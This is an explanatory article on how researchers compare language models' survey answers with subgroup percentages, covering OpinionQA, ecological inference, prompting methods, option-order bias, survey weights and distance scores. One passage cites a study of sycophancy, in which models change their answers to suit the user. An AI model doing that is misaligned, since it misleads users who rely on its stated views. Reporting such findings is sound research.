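# What Comparing a Language Model's Answers with Subgroup Survey Results Can Show About Whose Views It Represents

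## What is compared, and what "represents" can mean

Pollsters have long asked people multiple-choice questions about guns, vaccines or religion and published the answers by group. In recent years researchers have put the same questions to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and compared the distribution of each model's answers with the percentages for groups such as liberals, conservatives or people over 65. They usually conclude that a model "represents" one group better than another. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) used a form of this method that many later studies have followed. It compared nine models with 60 demographic groups on a dataset called OpinionQA, made up of 1,498 questions from the American Trends Panel, the Pew Research Center's standing panel of US adults.

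Saying that a language model "represents" a group can mean several things, and supporting each claim takes quite different evidence. Group percentages are enough for some of these claims and nearly useless for others. Social scientists have known a closely related problem since 1950 as ecological inference, which means using totals for counties or precincts to learn about the people who live there. Much, but not all, of what they worked out also applies to language models.

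### One question, two sets of percentages

Respondents to the 2022 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that vaccines are safe. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement...*, took 340 of these respondents and had three language models predict their answers. With the five options folded into three, the people and two of the models look like this:

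| | Agree or strongly agree | Neither | Disagree or strongly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 respondents | 70% | 26% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61% | 5% | 34% |

The top row is a marginal, meaning the percentage of respondents who gave each answer to one question, taken by itself. This one covers the whole sample. The same row for only Republicans, or only women, would be a subgroup marginal. The other two rows are answer distributions, meaning the share or probability that a model gives to each option.

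Researchers can obtain a model's answer distribution in more than one way. Huang and Lee gave each model six facts about each respondent, such as age, education and party, asked ten times how that person would answer, kept the most common reply and tallied the 340 results. Santurkar and colleagues mostly asked each question without describing a person, and recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer letter. Both methods produce a row of percentages that looks just like the row for people.

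The human row is calculated from individual respondents' answers. Each respondent picks one option and has a survey weight, which corrects for some kinds of people being too rare or too common in the sample. A group's share for an option is the sum of the weights of the members who chose it. If four members have weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first and last of them agree that vaccines are safe, the group's share for "agree" is 50%. It would also be 50% if the two in the middle had agreed instead, so the share doesn't show which members chose the option.

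That loss matters once there is a second question. Suppose that in a group of 100 people, 50 say yes to one question and 50 say yes to another. The same 50 people might say yes both times, or everyone who says yes to one might say no to the other. The two marginals are identical in both cases, but the joint distribution, which is how often each combination of answers occurs in the same person, is very different. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) gives an example from Pew's data. Of the respondents it examined, 28.0% had both credit-card debt and a car loan, but the separate percentages for the two debts would have allowed any overlap from zero to 40.6%. Finding the 28.0% requires individual records, which are survey data that keep each respondent's answers and traits linked.

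Ecological inference is the attempt to do without such records and estimate how individuals or subgroups behave from totals for larger groups. Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, illustrate it with the US presidential election of 1968, in which George Wallace ran on a segregationist platform. Officials counted votes by county and not by race. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Black voters are 60% of a county's electorate and that Wallace won 24% of its vote. Write *b* for Wallace's share among Black voters and *w* for his share among everyone else. Then

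0.6 × *b* + 0.4 × *w* = 0.24

and this equation holds exactly, because every vote came from a voter in one of the two categories. Kuriwaki and McCartan call the general version the accounting identity. But *b* = 0 with *w* = 0.6 satisfies it, and so does 0.24 for both, and so does *b* = 0.4 with *w* = 0.

Statisticians call a quantity identified if an unlimited amount of the available kind of data would determine it exactly. Wallace's share of the county's vote is identified, but his share among Black voters is not, and it would be no easier to determine in a county ten times the size with the same percentages. Comparing many counties helps only with an assumption about how *b* and *w* vary from place to place, and a casual assumption can be badly wrong. In South Carolina, Wallace did worse in counties with more Black residents, as one would expect. In North Carolina he did better in such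 counties, because his support among white voters was higher where more Black people lived. A naive reader of the North Carolina returns would conclude that Black voters favored him, yet in a survey from the time only 0.3% of Black respondents who said they had voted in the former Confederate states reported voting for Wallace.

### Six claims and the data each needs

Someone who writes that a model represents group G may mean any of the following.

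| Claim | Data about people | Data about the model | Do subgroup marginals settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Its answers are close to G's on these questions | G's marginal for each question | Its answer distribution for each question | Yes |
| 2. Its answers are closer to G's than to other groups' | Marginals for G and for every rival group, on the same questions | The same | Yes, after checks for simpler explanations |
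| 3. Its answers go together across questions as G's do | Individual records, or tables that cross one question with another within G | Answers to several questions, linked to one another | No |
| 4. Its answers are a mixture in which G has a large share | Marginals for every group that might be in the mixture | Its answer distributions on many questions | Only with added assumptions |
| 5. It resembles individual members of G | Individual records, ideally of people who answered twice | A separate prediction for each person | No |
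| 6. It got its views from G | Who wrote the training text and who gave feedback on the model's replies | Ideally, versions trained with and without G's contribution | No |

The modest claim is that a model's answers are close to the survey results on a particular set of questions, and marginals are the right evidence for it. The claim covers only those questions, because a close match on one doesn't show that the model will match on another, even a similar one. Wu and Xiao asked Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each answer option, about two neighboring items from a 2017 Pew survey. On whether men and women are similar in their workplace abilities, the model put the share saying "similar" at 61%, against 63% in the survey. On whether they are similar in their approach to parenting, it put the share at 57%, against 33.5% in the survey.

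A model can be closer to G than to other groups without being close to G. In the OpinionQA results, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 matched liberals better than it matched conservatives. An older and much cruder model, ada, matched liberals better than text-davinci-003 did, but matched conservatives better still. So a model that leans liberal can represent liberals less well than one that leans conservative. Comparisons between groups also need checks, because a model can be nearer to one group for reasons unrelated to that group's opinions. For example, a model that splits its answers evenly on a yes-or-no question is nearer to a group that splits 55 to 45 than to one that splits 80 to 20, even if it picked its answers by coin flip.

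Marginals are not enough to support a claim about how answers go together. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) point out that a model might match the level of support for each of two policies but miss that most people who support one oppose the other. They used 193 questions from the World Values Survey to compare prompting a model to imitate a given group with using OpinionGPT, a set of model versions trained on text by members of different groups. OpinionGPT came closer to the groups' marginals, the prompted model did slightly better on the correlations between questions, and neither reproduced the human pattern of correlations. However, they calculated these correlations across the averages of ten subgroups, so even this stricter test does not show whether a model reproduces how individual people's answers go together.

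A researcher who asks the model each question in a fresh session also gets no joint distribution to compare, because nothing links one answer to the next. Wu and Xiao linked the answers by including the model's answer to one question in the prompt for another. When they reversed the order of two questions about race, the simulated population changed by 11.9% of its total probability. That model therefore had no single joint distribution, because the result depended on the order of the questions.

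A model's answers can match one group's exactly even if they are a mixture of other groups' answers. If 80% of liberals, 60% of moderates and 40% of conservatives say yes to a question, a model that says yes 60% of the time matches the moderates exactly. But an equal blend of liberals and conservatives, with no moderates, also gives 60%. More questions can narrow the possibilities, provided that the groups differ in the right ways and the model's answers really are a blend of the groups on the analyst's list. The percentages alone cannot establish that the answers are such a blend.

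Matching a group's percentages can make a model less accurate about individual members. Suppose 60% of a group says yes and a model has no information that distinguishes one member from another. If it predicts yes for a randomly chosen 60% of them and no for the rest, it matches the group's percentages but is right about a given person 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If it predicts yes for everyone, it is right 60% of the time, but its distribution is 100% yes, which badly misrepresents the group.

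Huang and Lee found cases where better agreement with individuals did not come with a closer match to the overall distribution of answers. On vaccine safety, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with individuals best of the three models, scoring 0.32 on a scale (weighted kappa) where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An ordinary statistical model given the same six facts about each person scored 0.34. Yet Sonnet 4.6 had 34% of respondents disagreeing that vaccines are safe, about eight times the true share. On a second question, about confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety, rewriting the prompts in a formal style raised the same model's agreement with individuals but moved its overall distribution further from the human one. Validating a model for predicting individuals' answers therefore shows rather little about how well it reproduces the overall distribution, and vice versa.

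The last claim is about where the model's views came from, and resemblance is weak evidence for that. A model can resemble a group that wrote none of its training text if the people who did write it hold similar opinions. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of simulated retirement attitudes, repeats the warning that training text comes from a highly selected pool of people who write in public, and includes only what they choose to say there. Training a model on a group's writing also doesn't guarantee that it will resemble the group. Each of OpinionGPT's group versions was trained on Reddit forums where members of that group answer questions (r/AskAGerman, for instance), so the source of its slant is known, but these versions still didn't reproduce their groups' patterns of correlations.

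### What a model's 60% is a percentage of

The likeness to ecological inference is limited. In both cases the analyst has totals and wants something finer, but in the Wallace example *b* and *w* had true values, which a complete set of marked ballots with names on them would have revealed. When a language model gives 60% to an answer, no individual choices lie behind the figure, so the accounting identity has nothing to add up. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) makes the underlying point that a survey exists to collect statistics over individuals, so putting its questions to a model is a different undertaking from putting them to people.

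*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) explicitly compares the model to a call center with a hidden pool of human agents, drawn at random from the population, one of whom answers each query. The size of the pool measures how much the model captures about the population. This is a useful way to quantify a simulation's quality, but it doesn't justify asking how many of the agents are conservatives, because the agents are part of the analogy. The same caution applies to mixture weights, the shares in which group distributions would have to be combined to reproduce a model's answers. In an election, such a share estimates a fact about voters, whereas for a model it describes which blend of groups would give similar percentages.

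What the 60% measures depends on how the researcher obtained it. It may be a probability that the model computed once, the share of yes answers over repeated runs, or a tally over many simulated respondents (personas), each described in a prompt. In a tally, the answers vary partly because the descriptions differ and partly because the model can answer the same description differently each time. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) separates these two sources of variance for GPT-5-mini. The model's inconsistency accounted for about 5% of the total variance in its answers on personal responsibility for climate change, and over 35% on political interest. The rest came from differences between the personas, whose descriptions the researcher supplies.

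*Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models that return probabilities by design, notes that the analyst still has to turn each respondent's distribution into a single answer. How the analyst does so can determine the final count. If a model gives each of 100 people a 60% chance of saying yes, picking the likelier answer for each person yields 100 people who say yes, while drawing each answer at random with those odds yields about 60. Neither procedure shows whether 60% of such people would actually say yes, and Wu and Xiao insist that only a comparison with human data can show that.

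The human 60% can also have two explanations. Disagreement may be stable, with 60 people in 100 who would always say yes and 40 who would always say no. Or each of the 100 may waver, saying yes on six occasions out of ten. Wu and Xiao note that records with one answer per person cannot distinguish these cases. Asking everyone twice can, because nobody changes their answer if disagreement is stable, while 48% do (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) if everyone wavers independently.

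People's survey answers seem to be only partly stable. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, asked people the same two-option question twice within one survey, with other questions in between. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23.0% gave a different answer the second time, and in a panel study from 1948 the figure ranged from 11% to 33%. Researchers disagree about the reason. One old view is that many people have no real opinion on the subject, and another is that the questions are badly written. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, proposed that people hold several conflicting considerations and answer from whichever is on their mind. Jenke and King attribute much of the switching to randomness in human choice itself. In support, they report that improving the wording of four questions from a national election survey did not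 significantly change how often people switched.

None of this affects claims about closeness, since a marginal is the same however it arose, but it does matter for claims about individuals. If about a quarter of people contradict themselves within minutes, a model that fails to predict someone's recorded answer may have missed something lasting about that person or just a passing mood, and only repeated answers can separate the two. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) does this for 2,057 people who answered 49 items on two occasions, dividing the variation in their answers into a person's general tendency, their lasting view on a particular item, a shift on the day and a transient remainder. Some evaluations now scale a model's accuracy by how consistently each participant answers, which seems a fair way to score the model.

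Survey analysts also have an advantage over people who study elections, because most surveys start out as individual records. The secret ballot destroys the link between voter and vote, so election researchers must work from totals. Santurkar and colleagues computed their group percentages from individual answers, traits and weights, and Wu and Xiao later found the linked answers they needed in the Pew files distributed with OpinionQA. Access is sometimes harder. The retirement study in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* used European records that may not leave a secure environment, so its models had to run there. But when a data file is public, a researcher who averages it into subgroup marginals is choosing to discard the information about individuals.

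### How the OpinionQA study limited its own claim

Santurkar and colleagues claimed less for their scores than later users sometimes do. They offered the dataset and metrics as probes for noticing when a model misrepresents someone, "not as a benchmark that should be indiscriminately optimized". They note that a higher score is not always better, since matching some groups would mean matching racist views, and that no model can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion. Throughout, they use "alignment" to mean agreement with a stated group of people, so its value depends on the group.

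"Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?" also declines to credit models with opinions. A footnote explains that "LM opinions" is shorthand, and that the authors see the models as reflecting the opinions of the humans involved in their design. That second point is already a claim about where the views came from, and other results in the paper make it tempting to go further. The models that OpenAI had tuned with human feedback were closest to people who were liberal, well-educated and well-off. Those groups resembled the paid raters whom OpenAI had described in an earlier paper. Almost none of the raters were over 65, and people over 65 were among the groups that all the models matched poorly.

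In another footnote, the authors say they cannot conclude that their method recovers the raters' views, because the raters and data behind OpenAI's commercial models are not public. That restraint seems right. Hardly anyone doubts that the people who write the text and rate the replies shape a model's answers in some way, but identifying which group is responsible takes evidence from the training process, which a good match with survey percentages does not provide.

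Santurkar and colleagues note other limits on how far their results apply. The surveys cover only the United States, and respondents may adjust their answers to sound acceptable. The models chose among lettered options, which is seldom how people use them. The researchers mention some early evidence that a liberal lean also appears in other settings, but they leave open whether their multiple-choice results would hold in ordinary conversation.

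## Obtaining the model's answers and the group percentages

In late 2022 the EU Loneliness Survey asked people how often they lacked companionship, felt left out and felt isolated. The three answers add up to a score from 3 to 9. In Italy, adults aged 18 to 34 averaged 5.09 and those aged 65 or older averaged 4.19. Li, Rettinger and Beyer (2026), in *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?*, put the same questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra in two ways. When they repeatedly had it answer as one person from each age group, it averaged 5.33 for the younger group and 5.98 for the older, so the older group scored as lonelier. When they asked it to estimate how the scores were spread within each group, the averages were 4.95 and 4.10, close to the survey averages.

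So the same model represents older Italians' views either very inaccurately or almost correctly, depending on how the researcher asks. The survey percentages also depend on choices of method, although they look like plain facts in a table.

### Three ways to get percentages from a model

A language model writes by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and picking one. Researchers who use first-token probabilities give the model a question with lettered options, end the prompt with "Answer:" and read off the probabilities of "A", "B" and so on. Some probability always goes to other tokens, so they divide each letter's probability by the total for all the letters. Santurkar and colleagues got their distributions this way. One query gives a whole distribution, but only if the researcher can see the probabilities. Commercial services rarely show them,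 according to Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) in *GYROval*, a test of cultural values in twenty models.

The bigger problem is that a chatbot's reply may start with "Sure" or "I", in which case the letter probabilities describe a reply that it wouldn't have written. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the most likely letter with the answer the model actually wrote, using six chat models and 414 OpinionQA questions. The two disagreed 66% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13% for the largest. Including a sample answer of "C" in the instructions made "C" the largest model's most likely letter about 85% of the time. Those models are now old, but *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of simulated human behavior, tested later ones and found that percentages written out by the model worked better than token probabilities for every instruction-tuned model.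 It still used token probabilities for base models, which have only learned to continue text.

Researchers can also have the model answer many times and tally the results. The tally depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of token is. At temperature 1, the model draws each token with the probability it computed. At temperature *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales, which makes the most likely option even more likely when *T* is below 1. If a model puts 60% on yes and 40% on no, it will answer yes about 64% of the time at temperature 0.7, 88% at 0.2 and always at zero. These figures apply to a one-token answer. If the model reasons in writing first, temperature affects every token, and its effect on the tally is hard to predict. Li and colleagues used 0.7 and Huang and Lee used 0.2, so their tallies would differ even for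 the same model and prompt.

The number of draws also affects how precisely the model's percentages can be estimated. One method in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) takes five draws, so its percentages can only be multiples of 20%. More draws make the estimate more precise, but they don't correct for a difference between the model and people. In an example from *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (Hou and Wang, 2026), the true share of people who would answer yes is 45%, and the model answers yes with probability 50%. A 95% confidence interval from 100 draws contains the human share 81% of the time. With 1,000 draws, that falls to 11%, because the interval is narrower but still centered near the model's 50%.

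The remaining method is to ask the model to state the percentages, for instance "A: 25%, B: 20%, C: 45%, D: 10%". Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared this with the alternatives, scoring each by the share of answers that would have to move to another option to match the human distribution. GPT-4 scored 0.23 with stated percentages, 0.28 when it wrote a string of 30 sample answers, and 0.55 with first-token probabilities. Splitting the answers evenly over the options would have scored 0.36, so using first-token probabilities made GPT-4 look worse than an even split. They also told models the odds of a biased coin and asked for a flip. The token probabilities didn't match the odds in the prompt, whereas stated percentages and strings of 30 flips came much closer.

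*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods on ten open-weight models, with 32 million simulated answers. Stated percentages matched subgroups well on all four surveys, and having the model reason first didn't reliably help. In the loneliness study, stated percentages gave a more accurate age gap than simulated answers in all four countries for GPT-5.6 Terra and Mistral Small 4. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, simulated answers gave the more accurate gap, although stated percentages gave more accurate averages for each group.

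One reason for the difference is that simulated answers tend to bunch together. Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorBench*, tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that general-purpose models underestimate how much people's responses vary. But stated percentages also measure how well a model can predict a group's answers, and a model that correctly predicts how conservatives answer may give very different answers itself. Tallying written replies is therefore the better way to learn which views users will encounter, while stated percentages suit a claim about how accurately the model can describe a group.

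### Refusals, middle options and unusable replies

Santurkar and colleagues left refusals out of the answer distribution and compared refusal rates separately. Suppose a model puts 96% on "refused", 3% on yes and 1% on no. Without the refusals, its distribution is 75% yes, which looks like a firm opinion but is based on only 4% of the probability. This can matter a lot because some models refuse often. The smallest Llama 2 chat model refused about half of the questions that Wang and colleagues asked. The refusal rate can also depend on layout. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), moving the "unknown" option changed whether the model answered or abstained on 7.8% of the items.

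Leaving out a middle option can change a result even more. On vaccine safety, GPT-5.4-mini was 30 points above Huang and Lee's respondents on "agree". If a researcher drops "neither" from both rows, the human figure rises from 70% to 95% (70 out of 74), and the gap shrinks to 5 points, because the comparison now covers only people who took a side. Keeping the option also shows a fault in all three of Huang and Lee's models, which almost never gave the neutral answer.

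Some replies fit none of the answer options, and discarding them is safe only if they resemble the rest. Li and colleagues discarded any reply that wasn't in the exact format requested. Overall, 99% of replies were usable, but under one wording, only about 85% were usable when DeepSeek answered as an older adult. Several of the discarded replies contained low loneliness scores, so the average loneliness score of the remaining replies may be too high.

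### Wording, and whom the model answers as

The loneliness study used three versions of the prompt's opening sentence, including "Answer the following survey as one adult" and "Take the perspective of one adult". For Sweden, GPT-5.6 Terra's gap between old and young ranged from −1.70 with one version to +0.90 with another. The average across versions was −0.47, compared with −1.30 in the survey. A study that used only one version could have reported a large gap in either direction, and reporting only the average would have hidden the variation between versions.

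A larger choice is whether to mention the group in the prompt. A default prompt contains only the question, and the researcher compares the model's one distribution with every group's percentages. This tests which groups the model resembles without being told to. A persona prompt has the model answer as a member of a named group, which gives a separate distribution for each group and tests how well the model can imitate them. Santurkar and colleagues tried three kinds of persona prompt: an answer to an earlier survey question, a short biography, and an instruction to pretend to be a group member. All three brought only modest improvement. Naming the group can also make the results worse. For example, stating the age group made Mistral Small 4's averages less accurate in all four countries.

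A persona can contain many traits. Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Random Silicon Sampling*, invented respondents by drawing eight traits from a group's percentages, then asked GPT-3.5 how each would vote in the 2020 US presidential election. Joe Biden's share ranged from 56.6% to 58.0% over ten runs, compared with 58.9% among the real respondents. This close match is less impressive because the traits included party and ideology, which strongly predict how someone votes. Hou and Wang point out that supplying such attitudes changes the task if the intended use starts from demographics alone. *Random Silicon Sampling* also draws each trait separately, so it will produce too many conservative Democrats.

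Even the order of traits in the profile can change a model's answers. When Huang and Lee moved party identification from the end of the profile to the start, agreement with individuals on vaccine oversight rose by 0.16 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on their kappa scale.

### Option order and the letter A

Models often favor an option because of its letter or its place in the list. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* put 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a large US census survey, to 43 models and measured their "A-bias". This is the probability of choosing "A", averaged over all orders of the answers, minus the probability expected if the letter made no difference (one half for two options, a quarter for four). All the models had a substantial A-bias.

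Take a yes-or-no question, with invented numbers. The researcher asks it once with yes as option A and once with no as option A:

| Order | Model chooses "A" | Model chooses "B" | Share for yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = yes, B = no | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| A = no, B = yes | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Average | 65% | 35% | 55% |

The A-bias is 65% − 50%, or 15 points. The corrected share for yes is 55%, the average of 70% and 40%. The first order alone would have made the model look like a group that is 70% in favor, and the second alone would have made it look like one that is 60% against.

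The correction gives each answer every position equally often, which cancels both a preference for the letter "A" and a preference for whatever comes first. It can't recover an opinion that isn't there. On a question with two answers, a model that always picks "A" averages 50–50, the same as a model that is evenly split between the answers. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* found the corrected answers of most models close to uniform. The result for each order is therefore worth reporting next to the average.

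The letter a model picks most often varies by model. In experiments by Zheng and colleagues that Didenko and colleagues review, LLaMA-30B picked "A" 35% of the time on balanced four-option questions, while GPT-3.5 picked "C" most often, at 32%. Removing the letters reduced the imbalance considerably, which suggests that the letter matters more than the position.

Averaging over every order of the answer options can take many prompts, since four options have 24 orders and five have 120. Rotating the list takes fewer. With three options, the researcher uses ABC, BCA and CAB, so each answer appears once in each position. If the researcher instead samples the model's answer repeatedly and counts the results, each sample can use a new random order.

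Scales such as "a great deal" to "not at all" are harder to handle because shuffling the options destroys their order. Santurkar and colleagues kept the survey's order for their main results and checked separately that other orders gave similar findings. Williams and colleagues reversed the scale for half of their samples. Reversal moved the average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a large shift, although their model was small. Reversing the scale cancels a bias towards either end but not a bias towards the middle option, which stays in the same place.

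Hou and Wang reasonably object that if the human survey used one fixed order, averaging over arbitrary orders gives the model a different task than people had. People are sensitive to order too. If the survey randomized its options, the model should see them randomized in the same way. If the survey used a fixed order, I would not treat the model's result in that order as more human-like, because models' order effects generally don't resemble people's. Reporting both the fixed-order result and the average lets readers see whether the conclusion depends on which one is used.

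Newer models have improved, but unevenly. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of how readily models change their answers to suit the user, found that models leaned towards the first-listed option by only 2.1 points on average in its opening questions. But in follow-up questions, GPT-5-mini leaned 16 points towards the first option when restating its view openly and 23 points towards the last when answering yes or no. Consistency also depends on how the answer is obtained. Ahnert and colleagues presented the same options with and without letters, in original and reversed order, and measured how well the answers agreed (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). For their largest models, agreement was 0.27 with first-token probabilities and 0.74 when software restricted the model to writing a valid option.

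Reordering the answer options can't remove a preference for the word "yes" or "no", because the model can choose the same word wherever it appears. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that current models, including reasoning models, can still have extreme preferences of this kind. Researchers can check for this by also asking the question in the opposite sense, so that the same opinion requires "yes" once and "no" once.

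### The group's percentages

Survey weights can change a group's percentage substantially. Suppose 80 of the 100 people over 65 in a panel are graduates, compared with only 30% of over-65s in the country. If 70% of the graduates and 40% of the others support a policy, support is 64% unweighted and 49% when weighted by education. A model at 62% is then within 2 points of the panel members but 13 points from the country's over-65s. Hou and Wang accept either comparison as long as the researcher says which it is, but a claim about "people over 65" requires the weighted one.

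Raking, a common weighting procedure, matches a sample to the population on separate totals such as age and sex, but combinations such as older men can still be over- or underrepresented. Unequal weights also make a sample less informative than an equally weighted one of the same size. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the 100 people above, it is about 39. In the Polish part of the loneliness survey, 219 young adults had an effective sample size of 93. Small samples affect closeness scores as well as margins of error.

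Santurkar and colleagues drew their 60 groups from the same respondents, so a widowed Protestant woman of 70 counts towards at least four of them. They found that models match both people over 65 and widowed people poorly, but these findings partly overlap because many widowed people are over 65. Comparing age bands avoids counting anyone twice, but it doesn't show that age is the reason for a difference. To show that, a researcher has to use the individual records to compare, say, older and younger people of the same party.

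The choice of survey matters even when the questions are identical. The loneliness study included a second sample from the same countries, recruited from online consumer panels instead of by random selection. In France, the gap between old and young was −1.00 in the random sample and −0.52 in the online sample. GPT-5.6 Terra's simulated answers gave a gap of −0.23, and its stated percentages gave −0.95. The stated percentages are therefore closer to the random sample's result, while the simulated answers are closer to the online sample's.

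The model also has to answer about the same place and time as the survey respondents did. A question about "the government" is ambiguous if the prompt names no country, and translation can change a question's meaning. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) gave its models the human survey's wording in the same language, with small changes to the instructions. Li and colleagues used English for all four countries and list this as a limitation.

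If a survey is old, the group's opinions may have changed since it was taken. Suppose 40% of a group supported a policy in 2017 and 60% do now. A model at 58% is 18 points from the old figure and 2 points from the new one. Someone using the 2017 data would report that the model misrepresents the group, even though it is close to the group's current view. The model Jev poorly matched the results of a 2017 Pew question on parenting. Part of that gap could reflect a change in opinion since then, but the 2017 data can't show how much.

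Another drawback of old surveys is that their results may be in the model's training data, so a close match could partly reflect memorization. To reduce this risk, Ahnert and colleagues included the 2025 German election, which took place after the release of the Llama 3 models they tested.

Finally, both rows need the same answer coding. For example, one group might be 45% yes, 30% no and 25% don't know, and another 57%, 38% and 5%. Without the "don't know" answers, both groups become 60% yes and 40% no. A model at 60% yes then matches both, although "don't know" answers are five times as common in one group as in the other. Dropping these answers is fine if the claim is about people with an opinion, and the instructions can restrict the model's answers to those people. When Li and colleagues asked the model to state percentages, they told it to cover only people who had answered all three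 questions, which is how they had filtered the survey.

### What a report must state

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reproduces GUIDE-LLM, a general checklist for behavioral research with language models. To repeat a comparison with survey percentages, another researcher needs these details:

- the model's exact name and version, the dates of the queries and whether reasoning was on, with the raw replies saved, because services don't always reveal when a model has changed
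- every prompt in full, including the language, any persona and the order of its traits
- how the answers became percentages: the method, the temperature, the number of draws, and any averaging over wordings
- the answer orders and labels used, with results for each order as well as the average
- the number of refusals, neutral answers and unusable replies for each group, and what the researcher did with them
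- the survey's name, dates, country, language and method of recruitment, with the question and options as respondents saw them
- the definition of each group, its actual and effective sample size, the weights, and which groups share members
- every option merged, dropped or given a number, for people and model alike
- whether the survey results were public before the model's training ended, if anyone outside the company can tell

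## Measuring closeness and ruling out simpler explanations

Once the model and the group each have a row of percentages, a researcher needs a number for how far apart the rows are. Many studies use the alignment score that Santurkar and colleagues introduced with OpinionQA in 2023, which is one minus the scaled distance between two answer distributions, averaged over questions. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) uses the same formula. The score is easy to calculate but hard to interpret, because a model can score better with one group than with another for reasons unrelated to either group's opinions.

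### How the score works

The distance in the formula is the Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance. Picture the answer options as piles of earth in a row. The distance is the least work that turns one row of piles into the other, where carrying all the earth one place along counts as 1. Here is an invented example:

| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not too much | Not at all |
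|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Model | 10% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Group, running total | 40% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| Model, running total | 10% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| Gap between running totals | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 |

To turn the model's row into the group's, 10% of the answers must move one place to the left, 10% two places and 10% three places. That makes a distance of 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.6. Adding up the gaps between the running totals gives the same result faster. The largest possible distance with four options is 3, when one row is entirely at the first option and the other entirely at the last. The scaled distance is therefore 0.6 / 3 = 0.2, and the score for this question is 0.8. For a question with *N* options, the formula is

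score = 1 − distance / (*N* − 1)

and the alignment score is the average over all the questions. On a yes-or-no question, the score is simply one minus the gap between the two shares for yes. Santurkar and colleagues put a final option such as "neither good nor bad" in the middle of the scale.

They chose this distance because it accounts for how far apart two answers are. Suppose everyone in a group answers "a great deal". A model that always says "a fair amount" scores 0.67, and one that always says "not at all" scores 0. Total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change, is 100% for both models. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same argument for scales that run from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree".

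Total variation is the better choice when the options have no order, as with religion or type of employer. Numbering such options would make some religions "closer" than others only because of their place in the list. With only two options, total variation and the scaled Wasserstein distance are identical.

Kullback-Leibler divergence is useful when a model shouldn't miss rare answers. For each option, it multiplies the group's share by the logarithm of the group's share divided by the model's, and adds up the results. If 5% of a group choose an option, that option contributes 0.01 to the divergence when the model's share is 4%, but 0.20 when the model's share is 0.1%. If the model's share is zero, the divergence is infinite, which makes the measure awkward for tallies of a few dozen replies, where zeros are common. The result also changes if the group and the model swap places in the formula.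 *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* put the model's shares first. It used this divergence instead of the Wasserstein distance because most of its census questions had unordered options.

The same data can score well on one measure and poorly on another. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts in Security* (2026) compared models with human experts and found high agreement by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, but consistently lower agreement on a score based on chi-square. Any such score is hard to interpret without a baseline.

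### How narrow the OpinionQA gaps are

Across 1,498 questions, the nine models in OpinionQA scored between 0.66 and 0.84 with the 60 groups. These scores indicate less agreement than they seem to, because a respondent who spreads its answers evenly over the options scores at least 0.5 with any group on an ordered scale. In the example above, an even spread would score 0.83, higher than the model. Huang and Lee report that the GPT-5.4-mini predictions in which every respondent agreed that vaccines are safe were 0.67 from the human distribution on a five-point scale. That distance converts to an alignment score of 0.83, even though the simulated population included no doubters.

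The differences between groups were small. The table gives the scores for two of the models, first with the answers in the survey's order and then in a random order:

| Model and answer order | Very conservative | Moderate | Very liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| j1-grande, survey order | 0.805 | 0.810 | 0.780 |
| j1-grande, random order | 0.796 | 0.806 | 0.779 |
| text-davinci-003, survey order | 0.661 | 0.705 | 0.711 |
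| text-davinci-003, random order | 0.639 | 0.687 | 0.703 |

With the answers in the survey's order, j1-grande, a base model from AI21 Labs, was 0.025 closer to very conservative people than to very liberal ones. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 was 0.050 closer to very liberal people. On a yes-or-no question, these gaps would be 2.5 and 5 percentage points.

A small gap can still mean a strong lean, because the gap between two groups' scores can't exceed the distance between the groups, and liberals and conservatives answer many Pew questions similarly. If two groups are 10 points apart on average, the largest possible gap is 0.10, so a gap of 0.05 is half the maximum. Reporting the distance between the groups next to the gap lets readers make this comparison.

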